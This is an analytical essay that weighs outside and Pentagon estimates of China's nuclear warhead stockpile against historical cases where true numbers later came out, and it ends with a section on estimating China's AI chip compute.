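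Kulacki criticized only the warhead numbers, which were a small part of a project mostly about tunnels. The tunnels are real, and outsiders can learn something from them. James Acton argued in a 2011 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that a country as worried about attack as China might well dig 3,000 miles of tunnels to protect a small force. Zhang, in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, likewise concluded that they were meant to help a few hundred weapons survive a first strike. Tunnels are partly a substitute for warheads, since a state that can hide its missiles needs fewer of them to be sure that some survive. China dug half of the network between about 1994 and 2009, and later estimates do not show the arsenal growing much in those years.

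Karber's work does point to a weakness in counting launchers. Mobile missiles can hide in tunnels, so there may be more of them than satellite images show. But most of the Rocket Force's missiles are conventional, and tunnels can shelter those too, along with troops and equipment, so the length of the tunnels is not a sound basis for estimating the number of warheads.

The claim continued to circulate after it was rebutted. RealClearDefense's *Chinese Nuclear Deceptions*, published after the silo fields were discovered, cited Karber on missiles in mountain tunnels and inferred that about 360 new silos could mean 3,600 warheads, or ten per silo. The article also includes a claim that Lewis had dismissed the silos as a wind farm, although he had helped discover the first field.

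## The Pentagon's annual figures since 2020

Chinese texts contain no warhead total, and the official figure most people quote comes from the US Defense Department. A US law passed for fiscal year 2000 requires the department to report to Congress every year on China's military, in classified and unclassified versions. According to the 2021 edition of the department's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China*, the reports must cover the "probable future course" of Chinese military development over the next 20 years as well as its present state. The department must therefore make forecasts, and it can keep its evidence in the classified version.

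The 2020 edition was the first to give a public estimate of the whole stockpile. It also forecast that the stockpile would at least double in a decade. At a briefing before its release, reporters asked about the basis for the forecast, including whether it relied only on the fissile material China already had. Sbragia (2020), then deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, replied in *Press Briefing on the 2020 China Military Power Report* that it was a broader assessment of China's stated intentions and its capacities, involving "numerous factors". His answer explained little, since China has never stated an intended size for its arsenal. Five years later, the nuclear chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) still gave a total and a forecast but no method.

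Outsiders cannot reproduce a number published this way, but they can check whether the editions agree with one another and whether the forecasts come true.

### Six editions

| Edition | Information up to | Current estimate | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Late 2019 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
| 2021 | End of 2020 | None in the summary | Up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
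| 2022 | End of 2021 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | Mid-2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | End of 2024 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) quoted the wording of the first estimate, and Kristensen and colleagues cite the figures for 2022 and 2023. The date for the 2024 figure comes from a defence official quoted in The Pulse of NH's *China nearly triples nuclear arsenal since 2020, Pentagon report says* (2024). The Pentagon appears not to have released a 2026 edition by early December. Zhang, writing on 1 December 2026, still used the forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The last two editions came out in the second half of December, so the next may be released soon.

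The cut-off dates are not always strict. The 2021 edition nominally covered events through the end of 2020, but it mentioned all three silo fields, even though construction on two of them began in 2021. The U.S. Department of Defense gave the end of 2021 as the cut-off for its 2022 edition, but it may not have applied that date strictly to the warhead figure either. A one-year error in the date would greatly change any growth rate calculated from these figures.

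The estimates are also coarse, since "over 400", "over 500" and "over 600" are minimums and each could mean any number up to the next hundred. The rise of 100 a year may look steady partly because the department reports round numbers as China passes them.

The main new claim in the Pentagon's 2025 report was that China had produced warheads more slowly than in previous years. An official quoted in 2024 said that China had passed 600 by the middle of that year, and the 2025 report put the total in the low 600s through the end of 2024. These figures are about six months apart. At the old pace of 100 warheads a year, China would have added 50 in that time, so if it had 605 in mid-2024, it would have ended the year with 655. Few people would call that the low 600s, but the difference is a few dozen warheads at most. The Pentagon may have direct evidence of slower production, but its published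 totals alone would be weak support for the claim.

Some numbers in the reports have looked like mistakes. The 2020 edition put the number of DF-26 launchers at 200, up from 80 a year earlier. The War Zone's *How China’s Ballistic Missile And Nuclear Arsenal Is Ballooning* (2020) noted that the Pentagon had not explained the increase and that experts wondered whether someone had copied the missile count into the launcher column. The DF-26 launcher figure was probably deliberate, because the Pentagon has since raised it to 300. The 2020 edition also gave both 200 and 250 as the number of short-range missile launchers, which was an error.

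### What "operational" means

"Operational" can mean deployed warheads, the whole stockpile, or every warhead made for a weapon already in service, wherever China stores the warhead.

The department has changed its terms for the warheads it counts from one edition to the next. In 2020 it used "operational" in the detailed nuclear section but not in the introduction or summary. In 2021 it forecast the number of "deliverable" warheads for 2027. It then returned to "operational", and in 2025 it referred simply to a "stockpile".

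Kristensen and colleagues object to calling stored Chinese warheads "operational" because they think the word misleads readers who know it from the American and Russian forces. The Pentagon largely agrees with them about how China stores its weapons. Its 2024 report described some Chinese units at heightened readiness and the rest in peacetime status, with launchers, missiles and warheads separated.

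The choice of meaning also helps to explain the largest gap between the two estimates. When the Pentagon published its first figure in September 2020, the FAS estimate was 320. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon’s 2020 China Report* (2020) reconciled them in two steps:

| Step | Warheads |
|---|---|
| FAS estimate in September 2020 | 320 |
| FAS estimate for late 2019, the date of the Pentagon's information | 290 |
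| The same, without warheads for weapons not yet in service and dormant bombs | About 215 |

In the second step, FAS removed warheads for the new DF-41, for two submarines still being fitted out, and for bombers it thought had no active nuclear role. The remaining total fits "low 200s" well, but FAS made the adjustment after seeing the Pentagon's figure. It also acknowledged that the Pentagon might have meant every warhead China had produced. In that case, FAS wrote, something unknown and "very confusing" was going on in how China assigned warheads to its missiles.

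If FAS was right about 2020, the Pentagon seems to have widened its definition of "operational" since then. Kristensen and colleagues can assign only about 450 warheads to launchers outside the three silo fields. If China had more than 600 warheads for weapons in service by mid-2024, about 150 of them would have been for the silos, but the Pentagon was then saying only that China had loaded at least some of the silos. A simpler explanation is that "operational" had come to mean the whole stockpile.

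A wider definition would make China's growth look faster than it was. The Pulse of NH reported nearly a tripling, which fits a rise from about 215 to 620 warheads, while Zhang describes a little more than a doubling, which fits a rise from 290 to 620. Both describe the same arsenal over nearly the same years, and they differ because FAS subtracted 75 warheads to get the lower starting figure.

### Extending the line

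Kristensen and colleagues think the forecast for 2030 simply extends the growth of 2019 to 2023, and that another five years of that growth gives the 1,500 warheads once projected for 2035. The next table repeats the calculation using 215 warheads at the end of 2019 and 500 in 2023, and allows for doubt about when in 2023 China reached 500.

| Date of the 500th warhead | Added per year | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
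|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 81 | 1,111 | 1,518 |
| End of 2023 | 71 | 999 | 1,355 |

Both rows come close to the Pentagon's figure for 2030, and the first almost exactly matches its figure for 2035.

The match does not prove that the Pentagon made its forecast this way. It first projected 1,000 warheads in its 2021 edition, before it had published any growth that it could extrapolate. That edition also described hundreds of new silos, as well as reactors and reprocessing plants that would give China more plutonium, and the Pentagon's analysts may have based the forecast on those. The method behind the 1,500 projection is clearer because, according to Korda, the department wrote that China would probably reach that number if it kept up its pace of modernisation. Extrapolating from the estimates published by then, low 200s and over 400, gives about 1,200 to 1,700 warheads for 2035, depending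 on when China passed 400.

Kristensen and colleagues call this growth potentially feasible, but a straight-line projection leaves out the choices China has yet to make. One warhead in every silo of the three new fields would raise the 2026 estimate from 620 to about 790. To reach 1,000, China would still need roughly 210 more warheads for other weapons. It is well able to add them, for example by putting several on each of the new DF-5s or by building more submarines.

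### The score so far

Most of the Pentagon's forecasts have target dates that are still in the future. The table includes one whose date has arrived, the 2020 edition's forecast of how many ICBM warheads would be able to threaten the United States.

| Forecast | Edition | Due | Position so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 ICBM warheads able to threaten the US | 2020 | 2025 | Too low: FAS counted 276 |
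| Stockpile at least doubles | 2020 | 2030 | Already true by 2023 |
| Up to 700 | 2021 | 2027 | Open: about 620 in 2026 |
| Over 1,000 | 2021 onwards | 2030 | Open: needs about 76 more a year |
| About 1,500 | 2022 | 2035 | Open: needs about 88 more a year |

The 2020 edition's forecast that China's arsenal would at least double was correct, but it was a poor guide to the arsenal's likely size. Doubling the low 200s gives about 430, and by the Pentagon's count China had passed 500 within about four years. The words "at least" meant that a higher total could not prove the forecast wrong, just as "up to" means that a lower total cannot disprove the forecast of 700. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Sees Faster Chinese Nuclear Expansion* (2021) observed that the next edition more than doubled the projection. The silo fields became publicly known between the two editions.

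The department has kept its forecast for 2030 despite reporting slower production and delays at China's new breeder reactors. The slowdown does not necessarily contradict the forecast, because China was far enough ahead of the required pace to slow down for a while. A constant yearly increase from 215 warheads at the end of 2019 to 1,000 at the end of 2030 would give about 570 at the end of 2024, when the stockpile was in the low 600s. The same increase would give about 640 at the end of 2025, slightly above the FAS estimate of 620.

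To reach 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030, China would have to speed up again. If it added only 20 a year, the latest increase in the FAS estimate, it would have about 720 by then. Korda judged in January 2026 that the expansion of the past five years had made 1,000 "increasingly plausible". That seems fair given the new silos and factories. The most recent figures show slower growth, which makes 1,000 less likely, but one slow year is not enough to settle the question.

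The Pentagon has omitted its forecast for 2035 since the 2023 edition, without giving a public reason. In 2025 it also began leaving out older judgements that had not changed, so Korda advises analysts to read several years of reports together. That change cannot explain why the forecast was already missing in 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon may have lost confidence in the forecast or preferred not to look so far ahead.

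### How the two estimates converged

In 2020 the Pentagon and FAS estimates of China's arsenal differed by about 100 warheads. The next table pairs each Pentagon figure with the following year's FAS estimate.

| Pentagon edition | Pentagon figure | FAS estimate a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | 350 |
| 2022 | Over 400 | 410 |
| 2023 | Over 500 | 500 |
| 2024 | Over 600 | 600 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | 620 |

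Kristensen and colleagues rely on assumed silo warheads to reach the Pentagon's recent totals, so their agreement with the Pentagon does not independently confirm the number. Two independent teams that were both close to the truth would also agree, but probably not this closely four times in a row.

FAS still provides a rough check on the Pentagon's figures. Uncertainty about the new silos alone makes its launcher count consistent with anywhere from about 450 to 770 warheads. If the Pentagon announced 1,500 warheads, FAS could show that the visible force was too small for that many, but it would have much more trouble distinguishing 550 from 650.

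SIPRI's figure repeats the FAS estimate, and other sources also provide less independent confirmation than they seem to. BusinessWorld's *Pentagon worried about China’s nuclear ambitions* reported in 2020 that the Pentagon's estimate was in line with an analysis by the Defense Intelligence Agency, but that agency is part of the Defense Department, so the agreement is unsurprising. The government may also learn from outsiders, as it perhaps did about the Jilantai silos, although the Pentagon may well have known about those already.

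Repetition also introduces errors. The 2026 Notebook by Kristensen and colleagues twice quotes the Pentagon's sentence about the stockpile remaining in the low 600s, once with the original "through 2024" and once with "through 2025". A reader who saw only the second version would think the Pentagon had reported eighteen months of near standstill instead of six.

### Too low, too high or exaggerated

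Critics who say the Pentagon undercounts include Schneider, a former Pentagon official who calls the annual report very good on many issues, and James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer. Their best evidence is the department's own record. Its 2020 forecast for ICBM warheads was too low, and a year later it admitted that China's expansion was exceeding "the pace and size" it had projected. Its figures from 2022 to 2024 were minimums. The first estimate omitted about a quarter of the weapons China had, if FAS read it correctly. Schneider also has some reason to doubt that there has been a slowdown, because there is little public evidence for one.

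But most of this shows that the department failed to foresee growth, which is different from undercounting existing weapons. It may have missed 75 warheads in 2020, far fewer than the thousands that some critics believe exist. Thousands of warheads would need far more fissile material than most estimates allow. The department also corrected its projection fairly quickly, more than doubling it within about fourteen months.

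Kristensen and colleagues suspect the opposite bias. They warn that government statements about China seldom come with evidence and may describe the worst case rather than the most likely one. Past overestimates support their suspicion, above all the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1984 forecast that China would have more than 800 warheads within ten years. They also cite the agency's 1999 projection of over 460 by 2020, which they call more than twice the Pentagon's figure for that year. This comparison is too harsh, because FAS's own estimate for 2020 was 320 warheads, which the projection exceeded by about 45 percent.

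The suspicion that the Pentagon exaggerates fits its estimates of China's current arsenal less well than its old forecasts. In 2020 the Trump administration was pressing China to join nuclear arms talks, and a large number would have helped its case. But the Pentagon's estimate was a third lower than FAS's, and FAS said at the time that this could weaken the administration's argument. In 2025 the Pentagon reported that the arsenal's growth had slowed, which did not make China look more threatening. People tend to believe an institution more readily when it publishes something against its own interest, as the Pentagon did both times.

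FAS has also erred on the low side. In September 2020 it welcomed the Pentagon's lower estimate of China's current stockpile, because more than doubling that number in a decade would give China fewer than 500 warheads, while doubling FAS's own estimate would give it over 600. Analysts who had spent years correcting inflated forecasts had good reason to expect another one, but by FAS's own count China had 600 warheads by 2025, five years earlier than even the higher figure implied.

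The Chinese government dismisses the reports as sensationalised and exaggerated. Its objection to their source is reasonable, since they come from a rival's armed forces, which show none of their evidence and have a budget to justify. The objection would be more persuasive if China gave its own figure. Without one, readers cannot tell whether an official who calls 600 warheads an exaggeration means that the true number is 550 or 300.

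Chinese state media have used the Pentagon's figure when it suited them. In September 2020 China Daily reported the estimate in the low 200s without disputing it and compared it with 3,800 American and 4,300 Russian warheads. It cited US experts who thought such a small arsenal should discourage Washington from dragging Beijing into arms talks. It also noted that the estimate was lower than some American politicians had claimed.

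## How similar estimates fared where the true numbers later came out

Nobody can check an estimate of China's arsenal until Beijing publishes a figure. For some other countries, a declaration, an inspection or a satellite photograph later revealed the true number, or something close to it. The best of the earlier estimates were within 2 percent, and the worst were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

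### Why estimates are hard to score

Abbot Smith helped write US National Intelligence Estimates, but he never had a good answer when trainees in intelligence courses asked how accurate they had been. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, he explained that he had once tried to count the right and wrong judgements and found it impossible. The agencies had issued 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950, containing at least 25,000 judgements. Smith guessed that the great majority were correct but too easy to deserve credit. Many others could not be checked, such as predictions of how a country would respond to an American action that never took place.

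The wording also made estimates hard to score. The agencies used "probable" to mean a chance of about 60 or 65 percent, so an event they called probable could fail to happen without proving them wrong. Such judgements can be scored only in large sets, by checking whether about that share came true. Numerical forecasts can also be hard to judge. Smith asked how far above 500 a missile count would have to be before a forecast of 500 was plainly wrong. Dividing the estimate by the later figure avoids having to set that threshold.

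In Smith's account of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, the agencies thought in March 1953 that the Soviet Union might test a thermonuclear device by mid-1955. It tested one on 12 August 1953, and six days later the agencies wrote that a test could come at any time. They had warned of the bomb well in advance but missed its date by up to two years, so whether the estimate counts as a success can depend heavily on who judges it.

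A forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts. A chapter in CIA's *Watching the Bear* criticises Cold War estimators for almost never considering that Soviet forces might respond to US policy, including policies that the estimates had prompted. If the Pentagon's forecast that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 helped to justify new missile defences, and China built more warheads to get past them, the forecast would look more accurate partly because it had influenced the outcome.

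### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in 1957 and put the first satellite into orbit that October. Over the next three years, US agencies forecast a Soviet force of hundreds of ICBMs, and American politicians argued over a "missile gap". In early 1960, the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

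The agencies disagreed widely. The table combines the 1960 forecasts, which CIA staff summarised in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), with the figures in a September 1961 national estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

| Source | ICBMs or launchers, 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
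| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

CIA's forecast for 1961, made only a year ahead, was 6 to 15 times the September estimate. Even the Army and Navy forecasts were too high by a factor of 2 to 5. Analysts later concluded that the Soviet Union had put its first ICBM on four launchers outside the test range, so the true number was probably near the bottom of the September estimate. The longer forecasts did no better. The agencies eventually expected 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, about half of what CIA had predicted for mid-1963.

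Smith traced the error mainly to US missile experts, who had judged how many ICBMs a country could manufacture in a given time after one successful test. Estimators turned this judgement of capacity into a forecast. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a smaller one. In 1969 Senator Thomas Dodd accused the agencies of falling for Nikita Khrushchev's boasts. Smith denied it and said the agencies had virtually no hard information beyond the test. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) conceded that the estimates had contributed to the crisis, but blamed it on the impression that Soviet missile and space successes had made on estimators, politicians and the public. Both accounts come from the agency under criticism, but both acknowledge how large the mistake was.

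In April 1960 a small team from several agencies correctly reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. The U.S. national estimate at the time projected 35 missiles on launchers by that summer. The agencies set up a permanent group to examine every suspected location, and took another 17 months to lower the national estimate to match the team's finding.

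Satellite photographs improved the estimates of Soviet ICBMs. They showed analysts that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges. Kristensen later made similar use of the Jilantai training area to predict what new Chinese silos would look like. By September 1961, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely. They had found evidence of five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in unsuspected places, and had found nothing in many of the places they had suspected.

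The same photographs supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, a force the Soviet Union had been building for three years. Analysts had the number about right but were wrong about how the missiles were based, because they had expected mobile units and found fixed sites. They made the opposite mistake with China's DF-2, expecting fixed sites for a missile that was mobile.

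After the missile gap proved false, the agencies began to underestimate the Soviet ICBM force. Dodd called their later forecasts "woefully conservative", and Smith accepted the criticism as just. Having corrected one exaggeration, the agencies were slow to recognise a real build-up, as Kristensen and his co-authors were with China after 2006.

### The Soviet stockpile

Photographs of launch sites did not show how many warheads the Soviet Union had made. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, which relayed a report in *The New York Times*, described this as 12,000 more than most people had believed. That implies a usual estimate of about 33,000, or 73 percent of Mikhailov's figure. The secret estimates of US agencies may have been different.

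The error for uranium was larger. Mikhailov said that Russia had more than twice as much highly enriched uranium as outsiders commonly thought, and the new estimate was over 1,200 tonnes. A year earlier, the United States had arranged to buy 500 tonnes, apparently believing this was most of the supply.

The most likely reason for both errors is that satellites can detect little of the warheads kept in bunkers or the uranium kept in storage. Analysts had to rely on production histories, which carried the same risk of a large error as the early estimates of China's plutonium.

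Mikhailov's figure is weaker evidence than a formal declaration. No inspector confirmed it, and his ministry had a reason to advertise a large uranium stock because Washington was considering buying more. That motive applies less to a warhead total that was already seven years out of date. If he was right, outsiders missed 12,000 warheads in the arsenal they watched most closely, about 19 times China's estimated total today.

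### The American and British declarations

On 3 May 2010 the United States declared its current stockpile for the first time, reporting 5,113 warheads as of September 2009 in *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). Norris and Kristensen (2009), in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2009*, had estimated 5,200 for January 2009, 87 too many. Some accounts put the error at 13 because the team's latest figure before the announcement was 5,100, according to Ploughshares Fund's *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts*. The fund had long paid for some of this counting and had an interest in the result, but either error is small.

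*Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, by Norris and Kristensen, listed 10,527 American warheads for 2001, and the US government's figure turned out to be 10,526. Counting launchers would not give so close a match. Norris and Kristensen were evidently reconstructing an official series from the parts that had become public, and they had plenty of official material. In 2004 the government announced that it would cut the stockpile by nearly half. In December 2007 it reported that it had done so and planned to remove another 15 percent by 2012. The 2009 Notebook could even cite a decision to modernise 63 percent of about 3,200 warheads of one type, which gave roughly 2,000.

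Later disclosures provided more tests.

| Date of official figure | Official figure | Notebook estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,113 | 5,200 | 1.7% too high |
| September 2013 | 4,804 | 4,650 | 3.2% too low |
| September 2014 | 4,717 | Within 43 | 0.9% |
| September 2015 | 4,571 | About 4,670 | About 2% too high |
| January 2017 | 4,018 | 4,480 | 11.5% too high |
| September 2023 | 3,748 | 3,708 | 1.1% too low |

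The 2014 figure comes from Kristensen's *Obama Administration Releases New Nuclear Warhead Numbers*. The 2013 error began with an email in which an official told the team that the stockpile was down by "approximately 85%" from its peak, but the true reduction was closer to 84 percent, according to Kristensen's *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified*. The peak was 31,255 warheads, so each percentage point represented more than 300. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Nuclear Stockpile Numbers Published Enroute To Hiroshima* explained that the 2015 estimate was too high because the government had retired warheads faster than in the previous three years.

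The largest error came from a cut that the government had not announced. On 2 January 2017, *United States nuclear forces, 2017* (Kristensen and Norris 2017) put the US stockpile at 4,480 warheads, unchanged over the year. Nine days later, Vice President Joe Biden disclosed that the administration had removed 553 warheads since September 2015. Kristensen, in *Obama Administration Announces Unilateral Nuclear Weapon Cuts*, thought they had come from the inactive reserve. If so, the cut would not have changed any missile or bomber that outsiders could see.

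Warheads outside the stockpile were even harder to estimate. When the US government resumed disclosure in 2024, it reported about 2,000 retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, compared with an estimate of 1,336. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* attributed the gap to slow work at the dismantlement plant, which had taken apart only 69 warheads in a year.

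The 2009 estimate was the hardest test, because after 2010 the team could start from a recent official total and estimate only the changes. But the disclosure confirmed only the total. The government still withheld the split between strategic and tactical weapons, so errors in the estimates for each type could have cancelled out.

Britain followed within weeks, when its foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that the stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads, of which up to 160 were "operationally available". Kristensen (2010), in *Britain Discloses Size of Nuclear Stockpile*, wrote that he and Norris had estimated 200, or 11 percent too few. Their table for 2009 had listed only 160, the limit Britain had already announced for operational warheads. Outsiders knew that figure but had to guess how many more warheads were in maintenance or reserve, which turned out to be about 65.

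Britain's declared figure of fewer than 200 warheads covered only operational ones, which weakens Lewis's inference from China's 2004 "smallest arsenal" claim. If Britain kept the same proportion in reserve then as in 2010, its whole stockpile could have been as high as about 280, so China could have had well over 200 warheads and still had the smallest stockpile.

A declared ceiling also gives only the maximum size of a stockpile, not its actual size. Britain planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260 instead. Analysts calculated in the Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021) that steady cuts would have brought the total to just under 200 by then, but they later concluded that it had never dropped below 225. Outsiders had also underestimated Britain's stockpile in the 1970s.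 After Britain declared its total, Kristensen (2011) worked out in *New Nuclear Notebook* that it had owned more than 500 warheads in that decade.

### Iraq, before and after

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let international inspectors visit the nuclear sites it declared. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN-backed inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned. Western analysts had mostly watched for centrifuges, but Iraq had put much of its effort into electromagnetic enrichment, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient.

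US agencies made the opposite error in October 2002, when they judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents, possibly 500. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear judgement. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led inspection team, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpile.

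Part of the case that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons rested on aluminium tubes it had tried to buy. CIA analysts thought the tubes were centrifuge parts, while specialists at the Energy Department thought, correctly, that they were better suited to artillery rockets. The deeper problem, according to the presidential commission that reviewed the failure in 2005, was that analysts had started by assuming Iraq had the weapons, partly because of what they had missed before 1991, and had in effect demanded proof that it did not. When inspectors found nothing, many analysts took this as a sign of good concealment.

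Some people reason the same way about China when they claim that its tunnels hold thousands of warheads. But the 2002 error is a poor guide to the mainstream estimates, since nobody doubts that China has an arsenal or that it dug the silos. The failure before 1991 is more relevant, because analysts who watch China's known plutonium reactors and enrichment plants could miss a plant they have not thought to look for, as they did in Iraq.

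### How far the findings apply to China

Four of these cases involve a whole stockpile at a particular date. The table shows how each error would change the current estimate of 620 Chinese warheads.

| Case | Estimate divided by later figure | China's total if 620 is wrong by the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States, January 2017 | 1.11 | About 560 |
| United States, 2009 | 1.02 | About 610 |
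| Britain, 2010 | 0.89 | About 700 |
| Soviet Union, 1986 | 0.73 | About 850 |

Four cases are too few to give a margin of error, and two of them come from the country that publishes the most. Still, even an error as large as the Soviet one would leave China's total far below 3,000 warheads. Zhang's central estimate of China's plutonium would also allow a total of 850 if each warhead used no more than 3.4 kg.

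Estimators did well when they could photograph the objects or when officials had told them most of the answer. They were not consistently better at counting launchers than warheads. The missile gap was an error about launchers, and the closest match of all was for American warheads. China's silos and submarines can be photographed. Its road-mobile missiles meet that condition only partly, because analysts often count garages instead of vehicles. Its warheads meet neither condition, except that the Pentagon publishes an annual figure.

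Estimates of current forces have been more reliable than projections, and this lesson applies to China almost unchanged. Smith called projecting numbers "the most precarious of all estimative exercises", especially more than two or three years ahead. He thought the agencies had done much better at forecasting new kinds of weapon. In 1954, for example, they expected a Soviet ICBM by about 1963 and no earlier than 1960, and it entered service in 1960. Forecasts of China's numbers were far too high in 1974 and 1984 and too low in 2020. More openness would improve such forecasts only a little, because a government cannot disclose a decision it has not made. But current estimates can be wrong too, as when the Air Force still credited the Soviet Union with about 50 ICBM launchers in September 1961. Both errors about Iraq were also in current estimates.

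The difference between open and closed countries matters most for the estimate of 620 Chinese warheads. The Federation of American Scientists cites its close American estimates as evidence of its skill. They do show that the team is careful, but they are weaker evidence that its China figures are right, because for China it has no warhead budgets, declared cuts or emails from officials about the size of a reduction. Kristensen and Norris themselves wrote that China's stockpile was harder to estimate than the American and Russian ones. An error of the same size also matters more for China because its stockpile is smaller. A hidden store of 100 warheads would have been 2 percent of the American stockpile in 2009 but would be 16 percent of China's estimated stockpile today.

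The British and Soviet estimates were both too low, probably because outsiders missed weapons in storage. China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage, so 620 might be too low as well. But Kristensen and colleagues already adjust their count to match the Pentagon's, which comes from US intelligence. In 2009 the American government's own announcements served the same purpose, but the US intelligence figure for China is itself an estimate. If it is wrong, the Notebook's total will probably be wrong by a similar amount and in the same direction.

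## How outsiders estimate China's AI compute

Outside analysts also try to count China's specialised chips for training and running AI models. As with missiles, they can photograph the buildings but not the contents. Unlike people who count warheads, they can also use the published accounts of foreign firms, which have sold Chinese companies many of these chips and many parts for their own.

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains open datasets on chips and data centres. Its estimates imply that at the end of 2025 China had AI computing power equivalent to about 1.9 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that about a third of it came from smuggled chips.

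### One unit for many chips

Analysts use the H100, a chip the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, as the standard unit of compute. To convert another chip, they divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method as Epoch.

The unit measures arithmetic but not memory or software, and accounting for those can change a comparison considerably. Epoch AI calculated what Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make in 2026 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. On that calculation, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large in arithmetic but 71 times as large in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory.

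The total of 1.9 million is the sum of Epoch AI's separate estimates. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) found that allegedly diverted chips, at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, amounted to roughly a quarter of the compute China had imported legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million from legal and domestic sources.

| Source of chips, to the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 | 710,000 |
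| Legal imports and older chips (the remainder) | About 490,000 |
| Smuggled chips (median) | 660,000 |
| Total | About 1,860,000 |

Epoch's 90 percent range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million, which alone would put the total between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The total also omits Chinese designers other than Huawei, such as Cambricon. If Huawei makes 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, as Epoch assumes elsewhere, these other designers would add about 180,000.

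Epoch AI has also estimated China's share of the world's AI compute in two ways. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure left out smuggled chips, which account for roughly another 3 percent. Epoch added them on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records instead and found that about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. The two results are close, but both come from Epoch and they cover different periods.

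### Legal sales and licences

The American chip companies Nvidia and AMD report their revenue every quarter. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch converts that revenue into chips. Epoch splits the revenue among products with the help of remarks on earnings calls, then divides each product's share by its average price. Prices are a weak point because large customers negotiate discounts. For one AMD chip, the price range is $10,000 to $20,000, so the same revenue could mean twice as many chips at the low price as at the high one.

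Estimating China's AI compute requires knowing the types of chips it has as well as the number. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024. Most were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to stay under the export limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Those H20s were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s, which would have cost $4.4 billion at $20,000 each.

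Legal imports are now harder to predict because they depend on two governments. Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. At a congressional hearing on 14 July 2026, US officials confirmed for the first time that Nvidia's much stronger H200 had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. They did not confirm how many had shipped, which could matter more than any other uncertainty about 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered a case in which the United States exported three million H200s that year. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so those sales alone would provide more computing power than China had in total at the end of 2025.

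### Huawei's production

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; see also Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Private estimates were much higher.

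| Estimator | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000, counting only the 910C model |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | About 800,000 |

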